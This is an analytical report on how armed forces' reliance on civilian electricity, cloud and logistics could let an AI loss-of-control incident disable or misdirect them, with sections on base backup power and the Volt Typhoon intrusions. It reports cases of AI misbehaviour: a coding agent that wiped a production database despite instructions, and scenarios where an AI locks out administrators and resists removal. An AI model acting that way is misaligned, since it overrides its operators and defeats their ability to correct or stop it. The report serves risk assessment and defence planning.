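# Military dependence on civilian power, cloud and logistics as a channel for AI loss of control

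## The question and the terms it needs

Armed forces have long depended on services that civilian organisations own and operate, chiefly electricity, computing, transport and software. A newer possibility is that these organisations hand much of the work to artificial intelligence (AI) and then lose control of it. A force might then be unable to fight, or might fight in the wrong place, even if all its own AI systems worked as intended.

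Suppose an armoured brigade in the United States receives orders to move to Poland. At its home base, the fuel pumps and the railway loading yard run on power from the local utility. The movement staff store the load plan, which assigns each vehicle to a train and a ship, on computers rented over the network from a commercial cloud company. A shipping line carries the tanks across the Atlantic. A contractor's software records the condition of each vehicle and lists the spare parts to pack. The brigade's commander has no authority over any of these four companies. If the power stays off for long enough, loading stops. If someone alters the load plan, the tanks may arrive at one port and their ammunition at another.

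The brigade is invented, but its dependence is not unusual. According to NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024), civilian assets that governments charter or requisition provide around 90 per cent of transport for large military operations. Commercial operators provide over 70 per cent of the satellite communications that defence uses. Local businesses supply, on average, around 75 per cent of host nation support, the help that a country gives to allied forces on its soil. NATO offers these figures as illustrations and does not explain how it measured them, so they give only a rough sense of scale. They also do not measure how long a force could manage without these services.

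During the Cold War, governments held many of the railways, ports, airfields and power grids and could easily transfer them to NATO in wartime. After the Soviet collapse, they spent less on civil preparedness and bought more from commercial suppliers. Merchant shipping was a partial exception, since states had long called on it. According to the Council on Geostrategy's *Securing strategic sealift* (2026), Britain chartered or requisitioned 45 vessels for the Falklands conflict and needed more than 60 merchant ships at the start of its operation in Iraq in 2003. More recently, Jacobus (2025) reported in *NATO calls European car logisticians to the rescue* that a NATO major general had addressed the congress of Europe's car-transport federation in Amsterdam because the alliance wanted the firms that deliver new cars to help move military vehicles.

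### What counts as loss of control

In writing on AI, "loss of control" means that people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on how severe the loss must be and how long it must last. Military readers may know the phrase in other senses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, cites US defence documents that use it for an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, for compromised information and for mishaps in air combat.

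The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code for developers of general-purpose models has a lower threshold because it does not require recovery to be hard. Its final text of July 2025, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

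Stix and colleagues cite an incident that the two definitions classify differently, in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The incident meets the EU code's literal definition because people had failed to direct the system reliably, but it falls outside the safety report's definition because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such minor incidents, because the code lists loss of control among its systemic risks, and a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They were comparing the code with the January 2025 edition of the safety report, which required "no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether that phrase covered cases where recovery was possible but ruinous. The 2026 wording does cover them, so the two definitions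 are now somewhat closer.

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives a third definition. Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The study also points out that there is no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

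Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. A malfunction that they can correct at once does not qualify. This definition is closer to the EU code's than to the safety report's, and it differs from the latter mainly in the word "readily". Recovery time matters to a force that relies on somebody else's service. If a port operator needs nine days to get an AI system out of its computers, the expense may be tolerable by national standards, and Bengio and colleagues might not call the recovery extremely costly, but a brigade that had to sail on the fourth day has missed its operation.

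An AI system does not need hostile aims for people to lose control of it. The usual worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend, but Stix and colleagues argue that a simple malfunction could also cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues add that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. If hackers shut off a utility using AI tools that they direct throughout, that is not a loss of control, even though the military base still loses power.

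Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control by its own actions, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Their analysis covers the active form. The passive form still matters for infrastructure, because a utility whose staff can no longer run the network by hand will find it harder to switch off any misbehaving system.

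### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Two of the 12 take place in critical infrastructure and two in military settings.

The mildest degree is deviation, which causes some harm but is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues take that threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjust it for inflation. The wiped database is one example. Another would be an AI dispatcher at a container port that sends a morning's lorries to the wrong gates until the shift manager overrides it. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control, and the dispatcher would also fail the test of "readily".

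Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. One example comes from a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. In another of their scenarios, AI causes electricity blackouts that start in the United States.

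Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and human extinction is its main case. An infrastructure version would need power, water and food supplies to collapse worldwide with nobody able to restart them. Four of the 12 scenarios reach this degree, and the other eight are bounded. Only the bounded degree matters for military dependence, because an army's supply lines are irrelevant after human extinction.

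Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, but they use the same dollar cost estimate for both, so no scenario can score high on one and low on the other. They accept that the proxy is imperfect. For military questions, damage to the economy can also be a poor guide to damage to a force. A two-day stoppage at a single port might cost far less than $1.4 billion and still strand the brigade if it had to load on those two days.

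### Stopping a service and falsifying it

A civilian service can fail its military customer by stopping or by going wrong while it runs. Interruption means that the service stops because of damage or an attack, as when a storm brings down a power line or an intruder locks a shipping line's booking system. Withholding means that the provider decides to stop the service, as when a cloud company closes the military's account or a shipowner refuses to enter a war zone. NATO (2026), in guidance on cooperation with the private sector, advises its members to "codify when and how civilian assets may be employed or withheld" in a crisis or conflict. This implies that governments expect some assets to be unavailable on demand.

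Corruption means the service keeps running but delivers false data, altered software or wrong instructions. For example, the brigade's load plan might open as usual but list the wrong ship.

When an AI system stops the service, the label depends on whether the provider decided to stop it. If an AI that manages customer accounts suspends the force's account against the company's wishes, that is an interruption. If the company's managers then shut down the whole platform to get rid of the AI, the second outage is withholding, and it may well last longer than the first. Regaining control of an AI system and keeping the service up are separate aims, and in the Kalra and Boudreaux scenario people have to give up the service to pursue control.

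Interruption and withholding disable the force, meaning that it cannot do what its commanders order. Corruption can redirect it, meaning that it acts, but towards an end or against a target that its commanders would not have chosen had they known the facts. Commanders usually learn of disabling quickly, because their orders are not carried out. They may not learn of redirecting until the tanks are unloaded at the wrong port, and every report until then will have looked normal. Corruption does not always redirect the force. If the mechanics notice that the parts records are false and stop trusting the software, the brigade has in practice lost the service, and it falls back on whatever it would have used in an outage.

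### The argument

The claim that civilian AI could take a force out of action rests on four premises.

1. Forces need civilian services for their missions.
2. Their buffers run out before service returns. A buffer is the time a mission can continue after a civilian service stops, on stored fuel, spare parts, local copies of data or manual work.
3. AI has, or will soon have, enough control of those services, or enough access to them, to stop or alter them.
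4. People could not regain control in time.

If all four hold, a force could lose its military capability, or misdirect it, although no military AI had failed.

Two of the premises are about time and need to be considered together. Suppose a base has enough fuel to run its generators for seven days. If engineers need three days to shut out the AI system that has tripped the local grid, and two more to restore supply, the base has two days of fuel to spare. If shutting the system out takes six days, the fuel runs out a day before power returns. The base loses power only if the two delays together exceed its reserve, so a force can protect itself by storing more or by helping its supplier recover faster. Engineers may also find a way to restore supply by hand before they have shut the AI out, in which case the reserve only has to last until the faster method succeeds.

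That arithmetic applies only to disabling. A corrupt service keeps running, so nobody starts the generators or reaches for the paper copy. For redirecting, the second premise must be replaced with the premise that nobody detects the falsehood before the force acts on it.

The third premise covers two routes, one in which an operator has given an AI system authority over the service and one in which a system running elsewhere breaks in. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that bear on the danger: the criticality of the process, the channels through which the AI can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. The vulnerability on the first route is the permission the operator grants, whereas an AI that breaks in acts without permission. The words "or will soon have" also make the premise partly a forecast, which evidence about today's systems can support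 but not settle.

All four premises must hold for the same service and the same mission. A base that could not work without electricity but has a month of fuel does not establish the argument, and neither does a cloud service that has no backup but no AI near its controls. Combining the base's need for electricity with the cloud service's lack of backup would make the argument look stronger than either case allows. Even where all four premises hold for one service, they show only that the loss could happen, not how likely it is.

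The conclusion also depends on what counts as a military AI. Here, a military AI is any AI system that a force, or someone acting for it, operates in military tasks. This includes a commercial language model that helps to plan operations on a military network, whoever built it. A civilian AI is one that a non-military organisation runs for non-military customers, even if a force also depends on its output. An example is a system that balances the grid for both a city and a nearby military base.

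This matters to anyone who thinks the armed forces, because they have the weapons, are the most dangerous place to lose control of AI. Stix and colleagues include both the military and critical infrastructure among their high-stakes settings, and they judge a deployment by its use as well as its surroundings. An AI that transliterates archive documents for an army presents a different risk from one that works in targeting. If the four premises hold, the same reasoning applies outside the army. A scheduling system in a commercial port could then carry more military risk than the army's transliteration system, and a government that kept AI out of every weapon and headquarters could still be unable to ship a brigade.

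## Electricity and how long bases can run without the public grid

The first two premises, that forces need a civilian service and that their buffers run out before it returns, are easiest to test with electricity. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs hundreds of bases, and public documents record how often they lose power, how long their generators last, and what broke when engineers deliberately cut bases off from the grid.

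### Who owns the wires

A military base in the United States normally buys its electricity from a civilian supplier. Power stations feed high-voltage transmission lines, transformers lower the voltage, and local distribution lines carry the power to the base. Another network of wires inside the base takes it to the headquarters, hangars and fuel pumps. Santos (2026), in *The Hidden Security Challenge*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, writes that US bases rely almost exclusively on the civilian grid.

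Civilian companies often own the electrical systems inside bases too. In 1997 Congress allowed the Pentagon to transfer these systems to utilities, a policy known as utility privatization. The Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the fence* (2025) gives an industry group's count of 369 privatized utilities for the Army, 174 for the Air Force and 58 for the Navy, but does not give the number that are electrical. At Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Sandhills Utility Services owns, operates and maintains the electrical system on a compound that trains special operations forces.

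The case for privatization is about incentives. Regulators let a utility recover its costs and earn a return on the capital it invests, so it gains by replacing old equipment, while a base commander with a fixed budget has reason to put the work off. The Atlantic Council adds that a utility contract becomes a bill the base must pay, which protects maintenance money from more urgent claims. The argument is plausible, although the return on capital could also lead a utility to prefer expensive projects to the ones a mission most needs. Privatization also gives a civilian company control of switches inside the base. If that company let an AI system run its network, the system might be able to operate those switches.

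### The availability rule

Section 2920 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations*, requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure by the end of fiscal year 2030 that all the energy each base needs for its critical missions is available at least 99.9 per cent of the time in every fiscal year. The secretary must also set standards for particular missions, ranging from 99.9 per cent to 99.9999 per cent for the most sensitive. The section's definitions cover missile fields, radars and satellite control facilities, among others, but exclude housing and shops. Both percentages were still in the law in August 2026.

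Availability of 99.9 per cent permits 8.76 hours without power a year, and 99.9999 per cent permits about 32 seconds. The rule applies to the power that reaches the mission, whatever its source, so a base with a poor grid connection can comply if its generators are reliable.

An annual percentage doesn't show whether the 8.76 hours would come as one long outage or as 525 interruptions of a minute each. Two sites in the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction President's Budget Submission, Defense-Wide Distribution Plan* show how misleading such a percentage can be.

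The first site, an Army Reserve centre in Mountain View, California, has no generation of its own and has averaged eight hours of outages a year. Power has therefore been available 99.91 per cent of the time on average, which would be enough to meet the legal threshold without any backup. But the Pentagon considers the risk of a long outage there high because of earthquakes and wildfires.

The other site is the Stallion area of White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the utility reported 41 outages in five years, lasting about five and a half hours on average. That is about 45 hours a year without power, or 99.5 per cent availability, which falls well short of the test. But a generator with one day's fuel could have covered an outage of average length, so Mountain View is probably more exposed despite its higher availability.

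A 14-day outage lasts 336 hours and would cut that year's availability to about 96 per cent, a clear breach. But if it happened once in 40 years and nothing else went wrong, the long-run average would be 8.4 hours of outage a year, which is inside the allowance. A base can therefore comply for 39 years in a row without its record giving any information about the year in which it will fail.

As of 2024, according to the Atlantic Council, the Pentagon's average system reliability was about 0.4 percentage points below the target, a level that implies roughly 44 hours of outages a year. Availability at critical missions may differ once their generators are running. In fiscal 2021, US bases had more than 6,000 outages and lost more than 3,000 days of power in total. That averages about half a day per outage, which a working generator can easily cover.

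### The first minute, the first day and the first fortnight

When grid power stops, batteries known as uninterruptible power supplies keep computers and radios running until the generators start. They typically cover gaps of less than 15 minutes. Equipment without this backup shuts down abruptly, even if the generator starts a few seconds later.

Since 2018, engineers from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have run exercises in which a base disconnects from the grid with little warning to the people on it. They had done so at 33 installations by 2025, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. In some exercises, the batteries were too old, or ran flat because a generator did not take over. One of the programme's leaders described a large communications room failing, followed by the phones and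 computers.

Other faults take a few hours to appear. Staff sometimes discovered that a generator fed only part of their building. Designers had often left air conditioning off the emergency circuits, so computer rooms had power but overheated and shut down. At one base, water pressure dropped just as a switch reset, and the fire-suppression system filled a hangar with foam.

Gest (2025), in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*, written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives a reason why such faults go unnoticed for years. At some bases, the monthly test ran the generator for a few minutes without cutting the utility supply, so nobody learned what it could support. Gest also describes the effects of an outage beyond the buildings. Drinking water can run out soon after the pumps stop, and sewage can overflow. When a day-care centre closes, soldiers leave their posts to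 collect their children.

Some bases cope well without the public grid. During an exercise at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, every facility with a working generator continued full operations, and security and emergency services were unaffected, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. This suggests that backup power can be enough for a day, at least where the generator works.

The Lincoln Laboratory exercises last up to 15 hours, less than a twentieth of two weeks. They test batteries, switches, wiring and people, but leave fuel supply and mechanical wear largely untested. They also reach bases slowly. Congress requires each military department to run at least five exercises a year through fiscal 2032, for a total of at least 15 a year across hundreds of installations. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the early exercises cost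 $250,000 to $500,000 each.

After the first day, fuel becomes the main constraint. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) found that a base typically stores enough diesel centrally to run its generators for two to seven days. Crews must carry the fuel from the central tank to each generator, and a large base may have too few people and trucks to do it. The Department of Defense expects any disruption longer than two to four days at Fort Bragg's special operations compound to harm critical missions.

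### How reliable the generators are

Marqusee and his colleagues at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, wrote their study because the usual reliability figures count failures per calendar year. An emergency generator stands idle for almost all of the year, so a low annual count is little evidence that it will run for two weeks without a break. The researchers looked instead for records of running hours and attempted starts.

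They then calculated the probability R that a generator is still supplying power t hours into an outage:

R(t) = A × (1 − S) × e^(−t/M)

A is the probability that the generator is in service when the outage begins, S is the probability that it fails to start, and M is the average number of hours it runs before breaking down. For well-maintained generators, A is 99.98 per cent, S is 0.13 per cent and M is 1,662 hours. For poorly maintained ones, A is 99.84 per cent, S is 1.65 per cent and M is 61 hours. A well-maintained generator's chance of running throughout a fortnight's outage is therefore 0.9998 × 0.9987 × e^(−336/1662), or about 82 per cent. Nearly all the risk is that it breaks down while running, since failure to start is rarely the problem in a long outage.

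The table shows the formula's results for both kinds of machine, along with the 90 per cent confidence ranges that Marqusee and his co-authors calculated for a very large base with 160 critical buildings.

| Length of outage | Well-maintained generator still running | Poorly maintained generator still running | All 160 buildings powered, one generator each | Microgrid meeting the whole critical load |
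|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 66% | 3–17% | 100% |
| 3 days | 96% | 30% | 0–1% | 100% |
| 7 days | 90% | 6% | 0% | 98–100% |
| 14 days | 82% | under 1% | 0% | 91–98% |

The column for 160 buildings looks alarming because it counts the loss of any one building as a failure. If each generator has a 98.4 per cent chance of lasting the day, the chance that all 160 do so is 0.984 to the power of 160, or about 8 per cent. After two weeks, such a base should expect to have 21 to 40 buildings without power. Whether that stops a mission depends on which buildings they are, and the base cannot choose them because a generator wired to one building cannot supply another. Even with a second generator at each of the most important buildings, the very large base has only an 8 to 50 per cent chance of keeping all of its top-priority load powered for two weeks, if that load is a quarter of the critical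 load.

A microgrid removes this weakness. It is a local network of generators, sometimes with solar panels and batteries, that can disconnect from the public grid and supply many buildings. If one generator fails, the others take up its load, and operators can cut off less important buildings to protect supply to the rest. The network usually has spare capacity because designers size it for the hour of highest demand in the year. One modelled base had at least five more generators than it needed for over 80 per cent of the year.

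These percentages rest on limited data. The figures for well-maintained generators come from a single set of 239, and the researchers had counts of attempted starts for only 35 of them. The figures for poorly maintained generators come from a survey of 147 in Hong Kong, which Marqusee and colleagues call only one example of poor maintenance. Still, the well-maintained generators ran more than twenty times as long on average, so it is hard to doubt that maintenance is important. In a separate survey of more than 200 military and civilian sites in North America, 17 per cent had below-average maintenance, meaning no formal schedule or one that was not followed.

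Another NREL study found that generators that also provide paid services to the grid are more reliable than those kept only for emergencies, because they run more often. This supports Congress's instruction in section 2920 that planners favour full-time power sources on the base over emergency generators.

### Failures that share a cause

The NREL model assumes that generators fail independently of one another. It leaves out floods, empty fuel tanks and faults in the base's own wiring, any of which can stop several generators at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This limitation matters more here than the size of the model's samples.

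Suppose a headquarters has three generators, each able to carry the full load alone, and each with a 0.2 probability of failing during a long outage. That is close to the probability that a well-maintained generator fails within a fortnight. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

If a tenth of the failures come from something that stops all three generators, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each generator also has a 0.18 chance of failing by itself, so the chance that all three do is 0.18 cubed, or about 0.006. The total chance of losing all three is about 2.6 per cent, more than three times the 0.8 per cent for fully independent failures. A fourth generator would cut the independent estimate from 0.8 to 0.16 per cent, but it would cut the estimate with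 shared failures only from 2.6 to about 2.1 per cent, because it would burn the same dirty fuel.

The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the true share will differ from base to base. The exercises suggest that it is not negligible, because tests that never cut the utility supply can miss the same kind of wiring error in many buildings. The radar station on Cape Cod in Massachusetts, which watches for missiles approaching the east coast, has a single point of failure: ageing switchgear that handles both commercial and generator power. Manufacturers no longer make the parts, so maintenance crews strip old equipment to keep the rest running. If the switchgear fails, the Department of Defense expects to lose the radar's coverage, even if the grid is working and the generators have fuel.

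A microgrid protects well against random breakdowns but can create a new way for all its generators to fail at once. A stand-alone generator needs no connection to a communication network, so an attacker cannot reach it that way. A microgrid has a controller that starts, stops and balances all its generators, and Marqusee and colleagues note that this exposes it to cyberattack like any other military network. An AI system that gained access to the controller could switch off every generator on the microgrid. The Pentagon plans to put the new Fort Bragg microgrid on a closed, restricted network, which should make such access much harder to gain.

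The same outage that cuts off grid power can also make fuel for backup generators scarce. The Department of Defense expects diesel to be scarce in a regional or lengthy power failure at Blount Island in Florida, where the Marine Corps loads munitions and equipment onto ships. It plans to install generators that can also burn natural gas. The base would then no longer depend on a single fuel, but it would still depend on a pipeline owned by someone else for the gas.

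### The 14-day requirement and the money behind it

The availability rule sets no number of days, but Section 2920 requires planners to record, for each base, how long its critical missions would need power in a disruption and how long the present supply would last. By 2020 the Army, Navy and Air Force had each set their own requirements for one to two weeks of backup power, according to NREL's *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*. The Pentagon's project sheets for Mountain View and Fort Bragg use a minimum of 14 days. A base that stores fuel for two to seven days is therefore 7 to 12 days short of the 14-day minimum, unless deliveries continue.

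The Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program is the main source of money for closing the gap. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $723.0 million, including $684.3 million to build 12 projects, nine in the United States and the others in Germany, Guam and Japan. The amount Congress approved may differ. For fiscal 2024, the Atlantic Council reports, the Pentagon requested $634 million and received $548 million.

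At Fort Bragg, the programme's project to supply one compound's entire critical load for 14 days, including a command centre and data facilities, would cost $80 million. It would install six megawatts of diesel generation, four megawatts of solar panels, a battery and a 100,000-gallon fuel tank. The Pentagon expected to finish it in May 2028. At a dozen projects a year, the programme would reach only about 50 sites in the four budget years up to 2030. Other funds also pay for backup power, and some bases already have microgrids, but many critical missions will probably still depend on generators for individual buildings when the legal deadline arrives. Microreactors, small nuclear plants that could run for years without refuelling, are unlikely to change that by 2030.

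### Data centres and the supply near bases

For decades US electricity demand was nearly flat, and base energy managers could assume that the grid would have enough power, but demand is now rising. Santos interviewed 26 people in defence, energy and government, and this rise was the main worry in every group. The interviewees attributed it to data centres and other computing infrastructure, new industry and the return of manufacturing to the United States. Supply and transmission are growing more slowly than demand, so bases now compete for power with other large customers. The Atlantic Council cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, double their level at the time of the forecast.

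Much of this demand comes from AI. It matters here, even though it is not a loss of control, because a grid with little spare capacity is more likely to fail and slower to recover, whatever the trigger. A shortage alone would usually cause power cuts lasting hours, which generators can cover.

Most of the people Santos interviewed trusted the high-voltage transmission system and worried about local distribution lines, which fail more often. But she judges that the major risks to bases arise in the bulk system of power stations and transmission lines. The two views are compatible, because a broken local line cuts off one base for some hours, while a collapse of the bulk system could cut off a whole region, along with the depots that would send fuel. Her findings are opinions from a case study of Michigan, a state with few active bases, and do not measure spare capacity near any base.

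Santos's account of how institutions behave may be more useful. State regulators, who shape much of local grid planning, treat a base like any other large customer. The base's energy manager often has other duties and little authority. Commanders assume backup generation is sufficient and seldom check it, and they hesitate to report shortfalls because that would reveal a weakness. As a result, she argues, no single body is clearly responsible for ensuring that bases get the power their missions need.

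### Backup on the base or a stronger grid

One of two competing views on where to spend is that a base should be able to supply its own power. Congress leaned this way in section 2920, which directs planners to promote microgrids and power sources on the base. The engineering evidence supports this view for outages of up to two weeks, since a well-maintained microgrid with enough fuel would very probably carry the critical load throughout. The Pentagon can also build microgrids on its own land without waiting for a state regulator. On some bases, the wires inside the fence cause most of the outages, and a stronger public grid would not prevent those outages.

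The other view is that backup power only postpones the problem. Critical load is typically about 30 per cent of what a base uses, so even a perfect microgrid designed for critical missions may leave most of the base without power. The Atlantic Council puts the wait for major grid components, such as large transformers, at three to five years. If several failed together and engineers could not route power around them, 14 days of diesel would run out long before they were replaced. Proposed remedies include more private investment in base networks and, in Santos's brief, formal agreements with utilities on which military loads to restore first. Federal officials can also issue emergency orders to utilities.

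Strengthening the grid does not ensure that people can regain control of it. Spare lines and extra power stations help after a storm because the storm ends and crews can make repairs that last. An intruder who still had access, or an AI system that operators had failed to shut out, could trip the breakers again after each repair. Past outages, which averaged half a day, are therefore a weak guide to how long this kind would last. Hostile access is a real possibility, since the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has already entered the networks of US utilities.

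For the most important missions, it is better to invest first on the base, in 14 days of fuel, proper maintenance, a microgrid with a controller isolated from outside networks, and exercises long enough to require refuelling. On bases with all of these, an outage would need to last more than two weeks before the second premise held for their critical missions, whereas it could hold within the first week on bases with a few days' fuel and one generator per building.

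Even the best-prepared base controls only part of what it needs. The armoured brigade bound for Poland could pump fuel and load its vehicles onto the train using the base's own power. But the railway signals and the cranes at a commercial port would still need electricity from the public grid, and section 2920 doesn't cover them because it applies only to military installations.

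## Volt Typhoon and the utilities that serve US bases

An enemy could delay the brigade without attacking its base by targeting the companies that run the railway signals and port cranes. US officials believe China has spent years preparing for such attacks through Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has entered the networks of American power, water, transport and telephone companies. The case bears on the third premise because it shows how an outsider can get close to the controls of a civilian service. It also shows how long the owner may take to notice. It is not a case of losing control of an AI, since the hackers are people using mostly ordinary software.

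### The disclosures of 2023 and 2024

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Volt Typhoon had been targeting critical infrastructure since mid-2021 in Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that the group was developing ways to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But it also said the group typically spies, and thought the hackers intended to spy and stay hidden for as long as possible.

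Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint warning the same day about a technique called living off the land, in which intruders use the administrative programs already on a victim's computers (Lostri, 2023). The intruders bring in little malicious software for a scanner to recognise, and with a stolen password they look like an employee. A day later, US Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro said the intrusions had affected the Navy, though the extent of the breach was not yet clear (Taipei Times, 2023).

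In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger judgement in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks the hackers had kept access for at least five years. The agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to move from office networks to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, in order to disrupt it. This claim was broader than Microsoft's, which concerned communications, and drew on the agencies' own investigations inside victims' networks.

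The US agencies' foreign partners were more cautious in assessing the threat to their own countries. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to US infrastructure. But it expected that if US infrastructure were disrupted, Canada would be affected too, because the two countries' systems are connected.

### From the office network to the equipment

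A utility's office network handles email, bills and staff records. Its operational technology opens circuit breakers and starts pumps. If the two are fully separate, an intruder in the billing system cannot turn off the power. But many utilities connect them so that engineers can check a substation from their desks and managers can see up-to-date readings. Someone who steals an engineer's password may be able to use the same connection.

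CISA and its partners found that the hackers had moved between office servers at one water utility over nine months until they reached one next to the operational technology. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, which could have given the hackers access to them. In one confirmed case, the hackers reached a control system and could have moved to another.

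To cause a long outage, an attacker who reaches a control computer also needs to know which breaker supplies which customers and how the protective equipment will respond. Investigators therefore paid attention to the files the hackers copied. In one case these included diagrams and documents on control systems, switchgear and relays (the devices that trip a breaker when they detect a fault).

Once they had working passwords, the hackers did very little. They came back to the same organisations over several years, apparently to check that they could still get in, and they may have used the stolen passwords only during working hours so as not to set off alarms.

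Removing the intruders is slow. CISA advises victims to assume that the intruders have every password, disconnect the office network from the internet, reset all accounts, and reconnect only when senior managers are confident in the result. This matters for the fourth premise, that people could not regain control in time. A utility that first learned of the intrusion during a blackout would have to do all this while its engineers were trying to restore power, possibly without the remote connections they normally use.

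### A small utility in Massachusetts

In November 2023 the FBI called the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, which serves two towns northwest of Boston. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, suspected a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities, the caller told him that Littleton was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon. Lawler could not see why anyone would target his utility. It owned no power stations and was not part of the bulk electric system. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* notes that the town was not a major supplier to any military base either.

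The hackers had been in the utility's systems since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. They had taken information about operating procedures and the grid's layout. Boston 25 News reported that the intrusion did not affect the utility's operations or expose customer data, and according to CBS News, investigators caught the hackers before they gained control of any equipment.

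Lawler has been unusually open about what went wrong. An outside security contractor had not installed an update on the firewall. The utility did not change the passwords for key systems regularly. Its network was "flat", meaning anyone with an administrator's login could reach all of it. Dragos, the industrial security company that helped remove the hackers, adds that office and control traffic shared a network, that the utility lacked specialists, and that its staff received more security warnings than they could handle. Dragos sells the remedy for most of these problems, so it has reason to emphasise them, but its account fits Lawler's. He said a small utility lacks the staff to build a properly divided network. Littleton eventually rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help.

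Littleton is poor evidence of how fast a utility can remove an intruder. After the FBI's call, federal officials asked to keep watching the hackers, which left the network exposed for about another month. Officials would not wait like that if the intruder were cutting off power. The time before discovery is more informative. The hackers were inside for about nine months before the FBI warned the utility, which had installed sensors on its operational technology only a month or two before the call.

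Similar weaknesses could matter more elsewhere. CISA found that some victims were small organisations with limited security that provided essential services to larger ones or to important places. It may be hard to tell which of them supply a base. Morales Torres, a US Air Force sergeant writing in a personal capacity, argues in the 2026 essay *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* that no organisation keeps a combined record of which power, water and telephone systems each base needs and which of them hackers have entered. If he is right, officials with a list of 200 victims could not quickly identify those that mattered most to the armed forces.

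### Guam

Guam is home to five nuclear-powered attack submarines, a site for loading Tomahawk missiles and the US Air Force's largest stockpile of munitions, according to the Atlantic Council's *US military readiness in the Pacific requires strengthening Guam’s power grid*. The bases rely mainly on the Guam Power Authority, the island's only power company, although the Navy has its own 18-megawatt plant. The Navy is the authority's biggest customer and used 20 per cent of the authority's output in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*. An outage at the bases could delay refuelling, maintenance and the unloading of cargo, and interfere with radar and communications.

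Federal agents began visiting Melvyn Kwek, the authority's head of cybersecurity, in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *The US’s Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam* (2025). They asked him to examine his network, then asked to examine it themselves. Anvilogic, a security company summarising Bloomberg's findings, lists the power authority among the organisations that hackers entered. It adds that investigators found traces of Volt Typhoon at the telephone company Docomo Pacific and in the Guam government's networks.

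The government later sent specialists from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Coast Guard to install monitoring equipment, but some local organisations were wary. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that the power authority turned down an offer of monitoring from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, because it was concerned about outside oversight. Rival telephone companies did not want to reveal their weaknesses in front of each other.

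The public evidence is stronger for Guam as a whole than for any one company there. Microsoft and the US agencies both named the island, but the claim that hackers entered the power authority rests mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. When the local broadcaster KUAM asked about the report, the authority described a security programme dating from 2015 and its own fibre-optic network. It neither confirmed nor denied an intrusion in the answers KUAM published in *GPA releases FAQ on cybersecurity efforts following high-profile article*.

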